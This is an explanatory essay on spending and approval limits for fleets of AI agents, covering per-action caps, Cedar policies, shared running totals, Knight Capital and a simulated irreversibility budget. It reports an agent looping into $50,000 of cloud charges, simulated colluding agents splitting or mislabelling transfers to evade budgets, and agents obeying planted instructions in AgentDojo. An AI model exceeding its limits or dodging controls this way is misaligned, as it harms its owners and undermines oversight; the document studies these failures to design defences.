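# Approval limits for AI agents when the action is routine and the scale is not

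## Routine actions at abnormal scale

An approval limit lets a person or program act alone up to a set amount, beyond which they must stop or ask someone. For example, a shop assistant may refund up to $50 without calling the manager. Companies now need such limits for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to operate other software, for example to pay invoices, edit records or rent computers. An agent works fast and without pause, so it can do serious damage through many small actions, even if each one is permitted.

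Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a September report from Google's incident-response business, describes such a case at an unnamed global financial-services company. An agent with direct read and write access to the billing databases was reconciling anomalies in the company's accounting ledger. It reached a corrupted null value, a marker that normally means "nothing entered here", and the formatting tool it called to handle the record failed. A better-designed process would have stopped there or passed the record to a person, but this agent looped, trying to force a correction. In under an hour it made more than 15,000 paid calls to other software, an average of at least four per second, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live transactions. Nobody had attacked it. If the calls account for the whole bill, they cost roughly three dollars each.

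There are other cases like this one. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a study by the data-security firm Cyera, lists runaway bills and infinite-loop cloud charges among the ways agents have cost their users money. Out of more than 7,200 publicly reported incidents between September 2023 and May 2026, Cyera verified 344 in which agents had damaged an organisation, 188 of them with no outside attacker. Deleted data and code were far more common than lost money. Public reports are a poor sample, and a security vendor has an incentive to find such incidents, so the counts are evidence that they happen but not of how often.

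### What kind of action, and how much of it

It helps to distinguish action type from magnitude in an agent's behaviour. The action type is the kind of thing the agent does, such as "query a paid service" or "issue a refund", and it stays the same whether the agent does it once or ten thousand times. The magnitude is how much the agent does, through one action or many together, measured in dollars, records, machines or some other unit.

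The accounting agent went wrong on both action type and scale. Churchill (2026), who runs a group of agents himself, argues in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* that the agent could disrupt live transactions because someone had given it write access to the billing databases, when its job required reading ledgers and at most proposing changes. That seems right, but removing write access would have done little about the bill. The agent had legitimate reasons to make paid calls, and its last call was of the same type as its first, so a check on action type would have passed them all.

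Computer security has mostly focused on which types of action to allow. In *Access Control for Agentic AI*, Wei and Xiong (2026) reduce the classical problem to whether a given subject may perform a given operation on a given object under given conditions. This formulation leaves out how many times the subject has already performed the operation. Usage control, a later line of research, allowed permissions to change during use, but still assumed that people had written the program's behaviour in advance. A payroll program pays each employee once a month because a programmer wrote it that way. An agent chooses and revises its own steps as it goes, so whoever grants a permission cannot tell from the code how often the agent will use it. Wei and Xiong propose granting authority over effects, including the amount of money spent, whereas ordinary permissions only name the tools an agent may call.

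### Two hundred refund agents

In a hypothetical example, a retailer runs a fleet of 200 customer-service agents, where a fleet is a group of many agents acting for the same owner. Each agent may issue refunds of up to $50 each without approval. On a normal day, the fleet issues 4,000 refunds averaging $20, for a total of $80,000. This works out to 20 refunds and $400 per agent.

Then a faulty price feed leads every agent to conclude that customers have overpaid, and each agent issues a $50 refund every minute. The fleet is now paying out $10,000 a minute. It passes a normal day's spending after eight minutes and has paid out $600,000 after an hour.

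Each of those refunds is of a permitted type and none exceeds $50, so a supervisor who pulled one from the log would find an agent acting within its authority. Dividing the authority among 200 agents does not help, because they all read the same feed and so fail at the same time. Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulates a similar failure with fifty purchasing agents that all react to one price alert. A surge in refunds can also be legitimate, since a product recall could push them far above a normal day's level and the retailer would owe the money.

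### The parts of a limit

Suppose the retailer decides that refunds should not go above $100,000. To make that a working limit, it also has to decide what to measure, whose actions to add together, over what period, and what happens when the total reaches $100,000.

Web service operators have set such limits for years, and a draft internet standard now covers most of what a limit needs to specify. *RateLimit header fields for HTTP* (Polli, Martinez and Miller, 2026) defines a quota policy by a unit of measurement, a partition (the client, user or resource to which the quota applies), a time window and a number. One example combines a quota of 100 requests a minute, which limits bursts, with a quota of 1,000 a day, which limits the total. A client running at the full minute rate would use up its daily quota in ten minutes. The draft lets the server operator decide how to respond when a client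 exceeds a quota.

The choice of what to measure already makes a difference for the refund agents. The draft standard counts requests by default, so a retailer that copied it would count refunds. With the faulty feed, the fleet issues 200 refunds a minute and takes 20 minutes to reach the normal day's count of 4,000, by which time it has paid out $200,000. A limit set at the normal day's dollar total would trigger after eight minutes and $80,000. The count limit takes longer to trigger because the faulty refunds are also larger than usual.

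Whose actions to add together is an equally open question. The retailer could keep one sum per agent or one for the whole fleet. It could also keep a sum per customer, which would catch a person who collects refunds from several agents in turn. Wei and Xiong give a simple example of the problem with separate sums: if two agents each have permission to make one purchase, they will make two.

The window is the period over which a sum runs before old entries drop out. If the accounting agent's owner had set a limit of $60,000 a month, and the loop had started on the first of the month, the agent could have spent its $50,000 in an hour without reaching the limit. The limit also has to leave room for ordinary variation. If the retailer averages $80,000 a day, a limit of exactly $80,000 will trigger on many days when nothing is wrong.

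The software can respond to the threshold in several ways. It can record that the total has passed it and do nothing else. It can warn someone while the agents carry on. It can ask a person for approval and hold the action until they give it. It can refuse an action that would cross the threshold, though a smaller one might still go through. Or it can halt all activity of that kind until someone restarts it or a set time has passed.

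Churchill thinks most companies mistake the mild end of this range for the strong end, believing that a billing dashboard and a spending alert give them control over costs. If a run spends $50,000 in under an hour, the alert may arrive after the run is over. heise online's *Google Cloud hits the brakes on AI costs* similarly describes older cloud cost tools as software that reported and warned but did not intervene in running operations.

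Google has since added a tool that does intervene, and Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* explains its settings. This section lists them beside the refund cap from the example, using the same five parts for both.

| Part | Refund cap | Cloud spend cap |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Dollars in a single refund | Estimated cost at list prices, before discounts |
| Whose actions | One agent's | One project's use of one service |
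| Window | None; each refund stands alone | Calendar month |
| Number | $50 | Whatever amount the customer enters |
| Response | Refuse, or ask a person | Emails at 50%, 80% and 100%, then a pause on new use |

Customers can instead choose an "alerts only" budget, which sends the messages but never pauses anything. The two kinds of budget can look almost alike on a billing page, but they would have had very different effects on the accounting agent.

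Even the version with the pause can let spending exceed the cap. Google Cloud warns that enforcement is not instantaneous, because usage takes time to appear in the cost figures, and the customer pays for whatever accrues in the meantime. Requests already under way run to completion. Google therefore advises customers to set the cap slightly below their real limit. Faster failures require a larger margin. Each minute of delay would cost more than $800 at the accounting agent's pace and $10,000 at the refund fleet's. If a customer lifts the pause by hand in the middle of a month, the cap will not act again until the next month unless the customer also raises the amount.

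### Checks on the request, checks on a stored total

The refund cap in the table misses the faulty feed because it has no window. It is a request-only check, meaning that the software uses only the current request and compares its amount with $50. The same request therefore gets the same result however many came before it.

A stored-total check also uses a figure that the system keeps outside the request, such as the total the whole fleet has refunded in the past 24 hours. Peng (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, compares the two kinds of check using rules for a team that transfers credits. One rule denies any transfer of more than 10 credits. The other denies a transfer if it would bring the team's spending over the past 24 hours above the team's limit. The second rule needs much more machinery, because some component has to store the total, update it whenever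 money moves, and have it right when the system decides on a transfer.

An ordinary request-only check can't reliably enforce a limit on a total, even if the system looks up the current total and attaches it to each request. Peng gives the example of a team that has a daily limit of 10 credits and has spent 9. Two agents each ask to transfer 1 credit, at about the same time and from different accounts. Both checks use a total of 9, so each correctly allows one more credit. Both transfers go through, bringing the team's spending to 11. The database doesn't detect a conflict because the transfers debit different accounts. Peng calls this stale authorization, meaning that the system acts on a permission after the facts behind it have changed.

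The overshoot grows with 200 agents. Suppose the retailer has a fleet-wide limit of $100,000 a day and the total stands at $99,950, leaving room for one more $50 refund. If all 200 agents check the total before any of them adds to it, all 200 refunds pass and the day ends at $109,950. Preventing this requires checking and updating the total as a single operation, so that no two agents can use the same headroom.

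Human approval lengthens the time between checking the limit and paying from a fraction of a second to however long the reviewer takes. A manager may approve a refund that was within the limit when requested, after other agents have used up what remained of the limit. Unless the system has reserved the amount, it must check the total again before it pays.

Some tools for agents already use stored totals. Peng mentions Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which tracks each agent's costs, and Omnigent, a product that reads spending for a session, or for a user over a day, and can respond to a request with "ask" or "deny". Refunds require several kinds of totals, since a sensible rule may depend on a customer's recent refunds and on whether the shop has already reimbursed the order. Such a rule is more trustworthy when the company connects it closely to the system that moves the money.

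### Five answers

The retailer can limit its agents in five ways. It can whitelist the permitted action types, targets and recipients, and cap the size of each action. It can set a budget for the running total of its agents' actions and have software check each new action against what remains before the action takes effect. It can install a circuit breaker, as stock exchanges do, which halts activity once an observed disturbance passes a set size. It can tie authority to a declared alert level, as the armed forces do, so that a change in level changes which actions the agents may take without further approval. Or it can set no fixed number and have a person or a second system judge whether the refunds make sense in the circumstances.

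## The case for whitelists and caps on each action

The simplest way to limit the refund agents is to whitelist the actions they may take, cap the size of each one, and refuse everything else. The retailer's $50 refund cap is an example.

### Least privilege and refusal by default

The case for whitelists and caps on each action comes mainly from security engineers, who base it on principles much older than language models. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight of these principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One is least privilege, which means giving every program only the privileges its job requires. They valued it chiefly because it "limits the damage that can result from an accident or error", so it applies to an agent that makes mistakes as well as a hostile one.

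Many agents have far more access than they need. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) notes that an agent can typically call every tool, whether or not the current task requires it. Auth0's *Why AI Agents Need Their Own Permission Model* (2026), from a company that sells login and permission software, gives the example of a support agent that holds a permission called "billing:write" because the billing system offers nothing narrower. A customer asks for a full refund on a $10,000 order, and the agent pays it. Auth0 would replace that permission with one that means "issue refunds under $50". In its example, the system stores the $50 limit with the agent's permission. When the agent requests a $75 refund, the software refuses and asks a person, who sees the amount and the customer's name before deciding.

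Another of the 1975 principles is to refuse by default. Saltzer and Schroeder preferred this because people notice a mistaken refusal sooner than a mistaken permission. Suppose the retailer forgets to put gift cards on the whitelist. The agents can't issue any, and someone complains the same day. If the retailer had instead listed the forbidden actions and forgotten gift cards, the agents could have issued them for months before anyone noticed.

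A cap also spares the retailer from having to forecast harm. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, advises companies to treat the language model as an untrusted actor because nobody can predict its decisions. With a cap, the retailer only needs to know that it can afford a mistaken refund of $50, not how often a price feed will fail or how the agents will interpret it.

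### How a policy engine decides

If nobody can trust the model's plan, nobody can rely on the model to enforce the cap either. AWS therefore places the check in a gateway between the agent and its tools. The rules are written in Cedar, an open-source language that keeps permissions separate from the programs that use them. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Cedar* that programmers easily make mistakes when they bury permissions in an application's code, and that an auditor then has to read the program to find out who may do what.

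A Cedar request has four parts. The principal is whoever is asking, here a refund agent. The action is what the agent wants to do, the resource is what it wants to do it to, and the context holds further facts such as the amount. The retailer's cap could look like this:

```
permit (
  principal in Team::"refund_agents",
  action == Action::"IssueRefund",
  resource
)
when { context.amount <= 50 };
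```

Each rule either permits or forbids. The engine allows a request if at least one "permit" rule matches it and no "forbid" rule does. Otherwise, it refuses the request. In an AWS example, one rule permits refunds below $500 and another forbids refunds on orders more than 90 days old. A $40 refund on last week's order matches only the "permit" rule, so the engine allows it. The same refund on a four-month-old order matches both rules, and the engine refuses it because "forbid" overrides "permit". A $600 refund on last week's order matches neither rule, so the engine refuses it by default.

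Much of the protection comes from checking the details of each call. *ToolFence* (2026), which presents a guard system for agents, gives the example of a tool for sending money. If a whitelist names only the tool, the model can send money to any recipient. The system instead fixes the exact value of each sensitive detail before the agent starts work, and each permission can be used only once.

Rules this short are easy to check by eye. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes a refund tool with a limit of "$500 or less", but the policy it prints requires the amount to be less than 500, so a refund of exactly $500 fails. The error is harmless and visible in one line of the policy.

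Software can also check the rules. In another AWS example, a company refuses bulk discounts on limited-edition products, then edits the rule so that it refuses them only for orders above 200 units. The edit loosens the rule, although the added condition makes it look stricter, and an order for 73 units now qualifies for the discount. AWS's analysis tool compares the old and new versions mathematically and reports the change. Cutler and colleagues found that analysis questions about their example policies took 75 milliseconds on average to answer. Such analysis is practical partly because Cedar has no general loops and keeps no record of earlier requests.

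A $50 cap on each refund also avoids keeping a running total that a bug could make wrong for every agent at once. Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to minimise mechanisms that all users share, especially those with shared variables. They worried mainly about information leaking between users, but they also wanted users to be able to avoid harm from a mistake in a common component. A fleet-wide refund total is a shared variable. If a bug makes it too high, all 200 agents stop paying legitimate refunds, and if a bug makes it too low, they all carry on past the limit.

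A limit that relies on stored history can reset when that history is lost, as happens in a newer AWS product. AWS's *Temporal policies* documents rules that count or sum an agent's earlier actions within a session. When an administrator adds or updates such a rule, the service ends the sessions already under way, and the agents have to start new ones with an empty history and counts at zero.

### Company signing limits

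Companies and universities have long capped what a person can approve in a single action. Under Pepperdine University's *Summary of Execution of Documents Policy* (2024), designated approvers can authorise up to $25,000, one authorised officer up to $50,000, and any two officers up to $3 million. Two of the most senior executives, in consultation with the chief financial officer, can authorise up to 2% of the university's gross operating budget. Anything larger goes to the board.

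Approval limits vary widely between organisations. NeuGroup's *Talking Shop* (2023) collects anonymous answers from corporate finance staff about their companies' limits. At one company, financial planning managers approve anything below $25,000, and the chief executive must approve anything of $10 million or more. At another, with revenue below $5 billion, the chief executive or the finance chief can approve up to $25 million. The member who reported that figure stressed that it applies per expense, and thought the board would probably know about anything bigger. A third member warned that lower limits risk a bottleneck at the top.

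People's signing authority can also be limited to a whitelist of commitment types. ICANN (2026), which coordinates the internet's domain names, requires officers who delegate their signing authority to do so in writing and to specify the types of commitment the delegate may sign.

These ladders match the seniority of the approver to the size of the possible mistake, and they work well for agents too. Auth0's support agent can refund $5 on its own but has to ask a person before refunding $2,000. However, these ladders don't limit how many transactions someone can approve. Royal Roads University (2023), for example, sets its dollar limits per transaction and sends larger transactions to a more senior employee.

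This is tolerable for people partly because signing takes time. A manager with a $25,000 limit would have to sign 40 commitments to reach $1 million, and would probably have to explain some of them along the way. The accounting agent, at four calls a second, could make 40 commitments in ten seconds.

Where staff can spend quickly, some organisations also cap total spending. *Controls and limits for purchase card* (2006), from Oklahoma's human-services department (OKDHS), requires three controls on every card: merchant category codes, a limit of $2,500 on a single purchase, and a limit of at most $25,000 per cycle, which ten purchases of $2,500 would use up. But each total covers only one card, so staff with 200 cards could still spend $5 million in a cycle.

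### The refund fleet under the cap

The $50 cap passes all 12,000 refunds that the faulty price feed causes in its first hour. This happens because Cedar, as AWS promises, gives identical requests the same decision "regardless of evaluation order or system state". The same property makes Cedar's rules easy to analyse.

AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) calls controls without memory "necessary but often insufficient." It describes a runaway agent that makes dozens of trades in a loop, each of which passes its check even though the agent's total exposure is already above the risk limit. AWS had a reason to point out this weakness, because it was launching a product to fix it.

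Independent researchers agree about the gap. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 sources and rated ten families of security mechanism against seven requirements. No family did better than "partial" on the requirement to limit what an agent accumulates over many calls. That requirement was mainly about information, since an agent may combine items it was allowed to read individually, but the same reasoning applies to money.

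An obvious fix is to limit how many actions each agent can take. *SafeHarness* (2026), a security design for agents, does this with permission tokens that expire after a set time or number of calls. The retailer could allow each agent 40 refunds a day, twice the normal 20. It would have to store a count for each agent, but it still wouldn't need a shared count for the whole fleet.

With this limit, the fleet can pay out at most 200 × 40 × $50 = $400,000 a day. If the feed failed first thing in the morning, the agents would reach that figure in 40 minutes and stop. With the cap alone, they could pay out $14.4 million over 24 hours at the same pace. But $400,000 is still five times normal daily spending, because the agents can issue twice as many refunds as usual and each can be two and a half times the usual size.

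In general, if *n* agents can each take *k* actions in a period and each action has a maximum size of *c*, then the most they can do together is:

*n* × *k* × *c*

The retailer can't easily lower this bound to the $100,000 it wanted. With 200 agents, *k* × *c* would have to be $500. If it keeps the $50 cap, each agent gets ten refunds a day, half of what the average agent issues. If it keeps the 40 refunds, the cap falls to $12.50, less than the average refund. Either choice would block a large share of legitimate refunds on a normal day. The bound is so loose because it is calculated for a day when every agent uses its full count and every refund is at the cap, which happens when a feed is faulty but never on an ordinary day.

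The maximum total payout also grows with the number of agents. If the retailer doubles that number to 400 for the holiday season, the maximum rises to $800,000, even though nobody has changed a rule.

The total that a limit allows depends on the number of separate counts, which may be larger than the number of agents. AWS warns that its temporal limits apply within a single session and that a new session starts a new count. If the retailer's software opened a session for each customer, an agent with a limit of 40 refunds per session could issue 40 to every customer it served.

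This may not matter much for a small fleet. Five agents with the same limits could pay out at most $10,000 a day, which many retailers could absorb. That maximum would hold without a shared total, so there would be no risk of two agents spending the same remaining allowance.

### Bulk operations as a separate action type

Defenders of whitelists have a good reply to the problem of scale. They can say that refunding one customer and refunding everyone affected by a pricing error are different types of action, so the second should have its own tool and permission. AWS's examples include "ApplyBulkDiscount", which is available only to platinum customers who order at least 50 items. The retailer could similarly add a "refund batch" action and require a manager's approval for it. The whole sum would then appear in a single request, so an ordinary cap could apply to it. For actions that remove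 something, the retailer could also set a minimum that must remain.

Amazon made a change of this kind after one of its best-known outages, which disrupted S3, its storage service, in Northern Virginia on 28 February 2017. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, the S3 team was investigating why the billing system was running slowly. At 9:37 a.m. Pacific time, an authorised team member, following an established procedure, ran a command to remove a small number of servers from a subsystem that billing used. The team member entered one of the inputs incorrectly, and the command removed more servers than intended.

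Those servers supported two other subsystems. One kept the index of every stored object in the region, which S3 needed to retrieve, list, store or delete anything. The other allocated space for new objects and depended on the index. Both had lost so much capacity that they needed a full restart, which AWS had not done in its larger regions for many years. S3 had grown so much since then that the restart and its safety checks took longer than expected. The index began to serve some requests at 12:26 p.m. and recovered fully at 1:18. S3 was back to normal at 1:54, more than four hours after the command. Other Amazon services that relied on S3 also failed. For the first two hours, AWS couldn't update the status of individual services on its public status page, because the software for editing the page depended on S3.

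The employee had the authority to run the command and the procedure was routine, so a check on the type of action would not have stopped it. A cap on the number of servers per command could have prevented the outage. A whitelist of targets might have too, since the servers belonged to subsystems that the employee had not meant to touch. AWS instead changed the tool to remove capacity more slowly and to block any removal that would take a subsystem below its minimum required capacity.

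The minimum number of servers is the stronger of these safeguards against many small actions. It blocks any removal, large or small, that would leave too few servers, no matter who makes it. But the tool needs an accurate count of the remaining servers, even when several people or agents remove them at once. The check therefore depends on shared state, which the defenders of simple caps hoped to avoid.

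It is also harder to find a minimum for refunds. Engineers can estimate how many servers a storage subsystem needs to work, but money for refunds has no such natural floor. The retailer could create one by paying refunds from a separate account and putting $100,000 into it each morning, but the account balance would then serve as a running total.

Another weakness of a separate permission for bulk refunds is that it only works if agents use the bulk tool for bulk work. In the refund example, each of the 200 agents deals with one customer at a time, using the tool for single refunds, so none of them ever needs the manager's approval.

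## The case for a limit on the running total

The best evidence for limiting the running total comes from stock trading, where programs could send more than a thousand orders a second well before companies had AI agents. The US Securities and Exchange Commission requires brokers to limit the total exposure from their orders. One broker that failed to do so lost more than $460 million after 45 minutes of faulty trading.

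### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how Knight's order router, the program that sent orders to exchanges, divided each customer order into smaller ones. An old part of the router used a counter to add up the shares already traded for a customer order, and stopped sending smaller orders when the customer order was complete. Knight stopped using that part in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter elsewhere in the code without testing whether the old part still worked.

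In late July 2012, Knight installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on the old code. When the market opened on 1 August, customer orders with that setting reached the eighth server and started the old code, which kept sending orders without counting what it had already traded.

The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. The trades averaged about 100 shares, so their size was not unusual. By the time Knight stopped the router, the firm held about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold short (sold without owning) another $3.15 billion.

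Knight had a check that kept each order's price within 9.5% of the market price. That check could not catch unwanted orders at normal prices, and it didn't apply to these 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened.

Knight also had a limit on the total. Trades that its systems could not match to an unfilled customer order went into a holding account, which had a position limit of $2 million. If the unwanted positions built up evenly, they passed that limit within the first second. But Knight had not linked the limit to the software that sent orders, so the software kept sending them.

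Instead, Knight relied on people to watch the account. Their monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades had gone through, and it lagged when trading was heavy. It sent no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits, so whoever was watching had to remember them. Senior staff noticed the positions growing when the market opened, but they couldn't quickly tell which of the account's several sources of trades was at fault. The technology team tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked properly, and the old code started up there too.

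Knight knew how to build an automatic limit. One of its trading groups had software that shut down certain strategies when they passed their profit-and-loss limits.

### The Market Access Rule

The SEC found that Knight had broken the Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5), which covers brokers with direct access to exchanges. Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) announced the settlement as its first enforcement action under the rule.

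When it adopted the rule, the SEC (2010) gave an example that resembles what later happened to Knight. A faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, the program sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million, although each order is worth only $6,000.

The rule treats single orders and totals separately. Brokers must reject orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or that seem to be duplicates. They must also set a credit threshold for each customer and a capital threshold for their own trading, and reject any order that would take the total past the threshold. The SEC lets brokers choose the amounts, but expects them to consider each customer's business, finances and trading patterns, and to adjust the thresholds when needed.

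Software has to apply the threshold before an order reaches the exchange. During the consultation, one commenter wanted brokers to count only completed trades and to block further orders once those trades exceeded the threshold. The SEC instead requires brokers to count orders as they send them, because a firm can build up a large exposure very quickly. Counting every order can overstate the risk, since some trading strategies send many orders and complete few. The SEC therefore lets brokers count an order at less than its full value if they have a reasonable model of how likely it is to go through and keep checking the model's accuracy. It also suggests an early warning when the total approaches the threshold.

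A broker can avoid keeping a shared total by dividing a customer's limit among exchanges. In the SEC's example, a customer has a limit of $1 million and access to five exchanges, so the broker allows $200,000 at each. The broker can't then move an unused allowance between exchanges, so a customer who trades on only one can use only a fifth of the limit.

The rule was already in force when Knight's router failed, and Knight's own review had concluded that the firm complied. The reviewers had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. They did not consider that the monitoring tool could not block an order.

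### The irreversibility budget

A broker can measure its exposure in dollars because it mostly buys and sells. Agents take more varied actions, and the dollar amount of an action can be a poor guide to the harm. A company might be able to cancel a $20,000 draft order at no cost, but recover only part of the money once a supplier has filled the order, and none of it if the company has signed a long contract.

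Mohammadi and Laurent Bindschaedler, of the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, propose counting each action's residual loss, which is the loss that remains after the company has reversed or compensated for the action as far as it can. They call a limit on the sum of these losses an "irreversibility budget".

Since nobody knows the residual loss in advance, the system charges a cautious estimate to the budget. If *L* is the residual loss from an action, and γ is the required confidence, the charge *c* is the γ-quantile of *L*:

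*c* = the smallest amount *x* for which P(*L* ≤ *x*) ≥ γ

If γ is 0.95, the real loss should exceed the charge at most one time in twenty. Banks call this measure value-at-risk, and it has well-known flaws.

In the main example, a company that tries to undo a purchase recovers 75% of the purchase's value on average, but sometimes much less. In 95% of cases it loses no more than 52%. The system would therefore charge $10,400 for a $20,000 purchase, even though the average loss is $5,000.

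A pricing service calculates the charge for each action from a specification that people have written for the tool. A separate registry identifies the type of action from the tool the agent uses, the address it calls and the format of the request. The agent therefore can't lower the charge by describing a final transfer as refundable. If the registry doesn't recognise an action, the system charges it at the highest rate that could apply.

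Every action counts against three ledgers, each with its own budget: one for the agent, one for the workflow it belongs to and one for the whole organisation. Before an agent acts, the system tries to reserve the charge. It checks that, in each ledger,

*reserved* + *committed* + *c* ≤ *B*

In each of the three ledgers, *committed* is the total charge for actions that have taken effect in the current window, *reserved* is the total for actions that the system has allowed but that have not yet happened, and *B* is the budget. The system denies an action with charge *c* if *committed* + *reserved* + *c* exceeds *B* in any ledger. Otherwise it adds *c* to *reserved* in all three. Suppose an organisation has a budget of $250,000, with $180,000 committed and $65,000 reserved. A purchase with a charge of $10,400 would bring the total to $255,400, so the system denies it, even if the agent that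 requested it has spent nothing all day.

When an allowed action takes effect, the system confirms the reservation and commits the charge. If the agent abandons the action, the system cancels the reservation and the budget becomes available again. Successfully reversing an action also returns budget. The system checks and reserves budget in a single operation, so two agents can't both use the last credit, as they do in Peng's example of stale authorization.

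Someone with authority can still approve an action that the budget would block. The system then charges the action to a separate, audited allowance and leaves *B* unchanged. The design also limits how often this can happen, since approvals could otherwise become an easy way around the budget.

Keeping three ledgers doesn't have to slow agents down much. In a test on one machine, with everything kept in memory, reserving and confirming a charge took a median of 2.6 microseconds. A real system would take longer because it would have to save every entry and, if it ran on several machines, coordinate between them.

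### Fifty simulated buyers

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested the idea in a simulation, with no real agents or money. The simulated company has 50 purchasing agents, each with a limit of $50,000 per order and a limit on how often it can order. The company can tolerate $250,000 of residual loss in a trading day, which the simulation divides into 1,000 steps.

On an ordinary step, each agent has a 0.05% chance of proposing a purchase, with a median value of about $15,000. Then all the agents receive the same price alert, and the chance rises to 5% for 50 steps. At these rates, the fleet proposes about 125 purchases during those 50 steps and about 24 during the rest of the day.

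With only the checks on each agent, losses exceeded the company's tolerance in all 300 runs, even though every purchase had passed its checks. They averaged about $600,000, or 2.4 times the tolerance. With an irreversibility budget of $250,000, losses stayed within the tolerance in every run and settled at about $120,000, or 0.48 times the budget. They settled below the budget because the system counted 52% of each purchase's value against it, while the average loss was 25% of the value.

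The gap between per-agent checks and the budget widened as the fleet grew. Per-agent checks were safe with ten agents, but losses reached 9.7 times the tolerance with 200 agents and 48 times with 1,000. The budget kept losses near 0.48 times the tolerance at every size. The figure of 48 mostly follows from the set-up, because losses under per-agent checks were 20 times as large with 1,000 agents as with 50, while the company's tolerance stayed at $250,000. A company with 1,000 purchasing agents would probably have a larger tolerance, but it would still have to lower each agent's allowance whenever it added agents faster than it raised the tolerance.

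The budget also remained effective against splitting, in which someone divides one large action into several that each fall below a limit. In the simulated attack, colluding agents tried to move $1.5 million in small transfers. Per-agent checks let all of it through, for losses of 3.9 times the tolerance. The budget let through $459,000 no matter how finely the agents divided the transfers, because each charge to the budget depended on the amount at risk. With an added cap of 5% of the budget per agent, the attackers moved only $200,000, even with 40 agents.

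A circuit breaker that halted the fleet when observed losses reached the tolerance did less well. Losses ended at 1.03 times the tolerance when the breaker received loss data instantly, and at 2.2 times when the data arrived 50 steps late. By then the burst was over, so the delayed breaker was hardly better than no shared limit.

On a mixture of refundable and final purchases, charging for residual loss also let the agents complete 1.8 times as much business by value as a cap on total face value did. The advantage fell to 1.2 times when the purchases were more alike, so a company whose agents all do much the same thing may not gain enough to justify the extra work of pricing.

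### Failures of the irreversibility budget

The budget did block useful work. All the routine purchases before the burst went through, but only 14% of those in the burst did. Once the burst had used up the budget, even routine purchases had to wait for the next window. If the price alert was genuine and buying early would have saved money, the company would also have wanted most of the refused purchases.

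A larger budget allowed more of the burst, but when the budget was twice the company's tolerance, losses were too high in 33% of runs. Letting an outside authority approve up to 50 extra actions in a window worked better. This brought purchases after the burst back to 93% of their usual level and added $75,000 of approved exposure. In another simulation, a rogue workflow used up the budget that a second workflow needed. Limiting any one workflow to 60% of the total budget raised the second workflow's output from 48% to 89% of normal.

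More seriously, the budget's perfect record depended on correct charges. When the researchers halved the charges, losses exceeded the tolerance in 32% of runs, and nothing in the ledger showed the excess. When they multiplied the charges by four, the agents completed only 5% of the business they proposed. A company would quickly notice that drop in business, so it is safer to set charges too high than too low.

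Wrong labels did even more damage. When colluding agents got irreversible transfers classed as refundable, they moved $1 million, and losses exceeded the tolerance in 77% of runs. The registry is supposed to prevent this, but it relies on people to write the tool specifications correctly.

A charge that is right for one action can also be wrong when many happen at once. In another test, the event that set off the burst also reduced the average recovery from 75% to 25%, as might happen if 50 agents all tried to return the same goods to the same suppliers. The average loss rose to 75% of each purchase's value while the system still charged 52%, and losses exceeded the tolerance in 59% of runs. Raising the charges during the burst helped only if the system detected the change almost immediately. With a delay of five steps, losses exceeded the tolerance in 39% of runs, and with a delay of ten,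 the adjustment did not help.

Attackers could exploit the resets by spreading a campaign over several windows, because each new window gave them a fresh allowance. In a three-window campaign, the budget let through 72% of what they attempted. The researchers also tried a single ledger covering all three windows, with a limit of 1.5 times the tolerance, but it either stopped everything or made no difference.

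The researchers say the simulation makes the budget look too restrictive because it leaves out refunds, which would have freed some of the budget for more work. They say it also makes the budget look too safe because it builds in the correct prices, which a real company would have to estimate. The simulation is good evidence that separate limits on each agent don't add up to a limit on the fleet, but much weaker evidence on whether companies can price their agents' actions well enough.

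The simulation also assumes that many agents will act at once for the same reason. To check this, the researchers analysed 38,452 recorded runs from two public tests of AI agents, τ-bench and AgentDojo. In τ-bench, they treated repeated runs of the same task as a fleet of agents facing the same situation. An agent's choice of external action, such as a payment or a deletion, depended far more on the task than on the individual run. AgentDojo tests whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. On average, a planted instruction led to the same external action in 84% of the runs that shared it, and the lowest figure for any instruction was 48%.

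This supports the assumption that agents with the same information tend to act alike, as the 200 refund agents do with their faulty feed. The result is less surprising for τ-bench, because its agents had identical tasks. Neither test measures how often a company's agents would encounter a shared trigger, or how much money they would lose.

### Spending limits on the market

Companies can already buy tools that limit the running total, though mostly in dollars. Circle, which issues a digital dollar called USDC, lets the owner of an agent's wallet cap its transfers per transaction, day, week and month. If the owner sets no limit, the wallet can move 100 USDC a month. Stripe's *Issuing spending controls* describes similar limits for payment cards, with a default of $500 a day, and Stripe's *Issuing for agents* suggests giving each agent its own virtual card. AWS's *Create a payment session*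 describes how a company can let an agent spend up to, say, $100 in the next hour. The service denies payments once the agent has spent the $100 or the hour is up.

AI companies also let customers limit their spending on the models themselves. OpenAI's *Spend limits* covers monthly limits for a project or a whole organisation. Anthropic has a gateway that lets a company's developers share one account and can cap each developer's daily, weekly and monthly spending. *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* (Stephen and Babar, 2026) announced monthly caps for each project using Google's Gemini models.

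| Service | Period | Whose spending | How spending can pass the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | Transaction, day, week, month | One wallet | Recipients can use permissions granted earlier |
| Stripe | Purchase, day, week, month | One card, or all of a cardholder's cards | Total can lag by 30 seconds; tips and fees arrive later |
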